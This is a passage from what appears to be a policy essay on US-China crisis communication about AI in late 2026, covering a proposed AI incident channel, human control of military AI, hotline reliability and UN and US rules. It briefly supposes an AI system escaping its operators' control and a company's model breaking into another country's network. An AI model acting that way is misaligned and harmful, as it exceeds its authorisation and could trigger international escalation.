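These questions are the only safeguard discussed here that would still help if nobody noticed the assessment was false. They limit what officials do because of the assessment, though they don't correct it. Asking them takes very little time. But nobody has tested them in an experiment or, as far as is publicly known, in a crisis, and they include no standard for how much confidence would justify a visible or irreversible step.

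Phua accepts that delay can be dangerous. If China were about to attack, bombers that stayed at their bases to avoid frightening Beijing would be easy targets. The first question may also obscure the risks of secrecy. If Beijing discovered an alert that Washington had tried to conceal, Chinese officials might find it more alarming than one Washington had announced.

### The September 2026 summit

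American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. A few days earlier, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told reporters that the United States was proposing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments then published statements saying they would hold an AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

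*China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement gave few details. If a submarine went missing, the memorandum may matter more than the AI channel, because the two militaries could use the channels it covers to discuss any worrying event.

The AI channel seems better suited to cases where an AI system escapes its operators' control. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing. But a government that has received a false assessment usually doesn't know it is false, so it has no AI incident to report.

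Little is known about how the channel would work. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet, and a spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

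After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in two ways: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no major operation should begin without a human. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

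Either version would improve on the Lima promise by extending it beyond nuclear weapons, because a conventional attack on the wrong launchers could start the escalation. But neither would have stopped the false report about the ship's cargo.

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working or that the two militaries had signed the memorandum. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

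Some expert proposals go further than the governments have. Two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published recommendations shortly before the September summit, The Jerusalem Post reports. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that AI never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also calls for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the phrase for very different amounts of automation.

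The incident channel partly matches Jiang's hotline, but the governments have described it as a channel for AI incidents and have not said their militaries would run it. Neither government has publicly adopted Sisson's rule or Jiang's definition. Limits on cyberattacks would remove some of the most frightening signals if both sides obeyed them, but would not help an official tell spying from sabotage, because neither government has offered to stop spying.

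### What a line is worth if nobody answers

Beijing has often left American calls unanswered, so a new line could easily fail when Washington needs it. This is a serious objection to using a line to ask questions. In the worked example, the probability of attack is 42% if Beijing does not answer and 4% if it does. That assumes Beijing fails to answer 20% of the time in a tense but peaceful week. If it failed to answer 70% of the time, those probabilities would be about 17% and 11%. A call on such an unreliable line would give Washington very little information, though an unanswered call should not cause alarm either.

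The objection is weaker when a government uses the line to give the other side information. If an American company's model has entered a Chinese network, Washington can send the time of the intrusion and the addresses the model used, and Beijing can compare these with its own records without replying. A government could lie about whose software it was. But revealing secret access to a network usually means losing it, so a liar would have to give something up, which would make the message more believable than a general assurance.

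The two governments could also make an answer more likely by letting duty officers acknowledge a message without waiting for their leaders, and by writing some messages in advance, such as "we are investigating and have not ordered this". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy call for "a habit of talking", which would also help. If staff exchanged reports of minor incidents every week, officials would have some idea of which silences were normal. An equipment failure on a line that had always worked would then look more alarming, so officials would need a second way to test the line.

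Even with these measures, a Chinese duty officer might not dare to reply in a crisis over Taiwan. The line is still worth having because it costs little and could stop some false alarms about rogue software. But Washington should not wait for Beijing to answer before checking its own evidence.

### Rules at the UN and in Washington

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear states to keep such systems under human control. More than 100 countries voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution is not binding and contains no procedure for intelligence analysts to follow. Trump has since spoken against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

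American rules had been more specific. The framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from removing humans from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The senators' letter says the Trump administration has revoked the memorandum, and the framework may have lapsed with it. The defence act for 2025 still applies, because a president cannot revoke a law alone. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But that principle covers only carrying out a decision, not the assessments that inform it.

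Supporters of faster adoption argue that caution is also dangerous. China is building similar systems, and a side that needs hours to understand what the other understands in minutes could lose its forces or be tempted to act before it understands the situation. Faster warning also gives leaders more time, and Messmer, who worries about false alarms, agrees that AI in early-warning systems could reduce the risk of escalation this way. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate" decisions while remaining subordinate to human authority. Bessent argues that an American lead in AI is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

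Supporters can also point out that a months-long approval process may leave an analyst without software that would have found the repair log. People learn where a tool fails by using it, preferably before a crisis. An armed force that first used AI in a crisis would know less about the AI's mistakes than one that had used it every day for years.

This is a good reason to give analysts better search tools quickly and to test those tools on routine work, but it hardly justifies dropping safeguards that add almost no delay. A line warning readers that AI drew the conclusion takes seconds to write, and software can record its sources while it works. Only the slower checks trade speed for accuracy, and in a crisis that lasts for days, officials will often have time for them.
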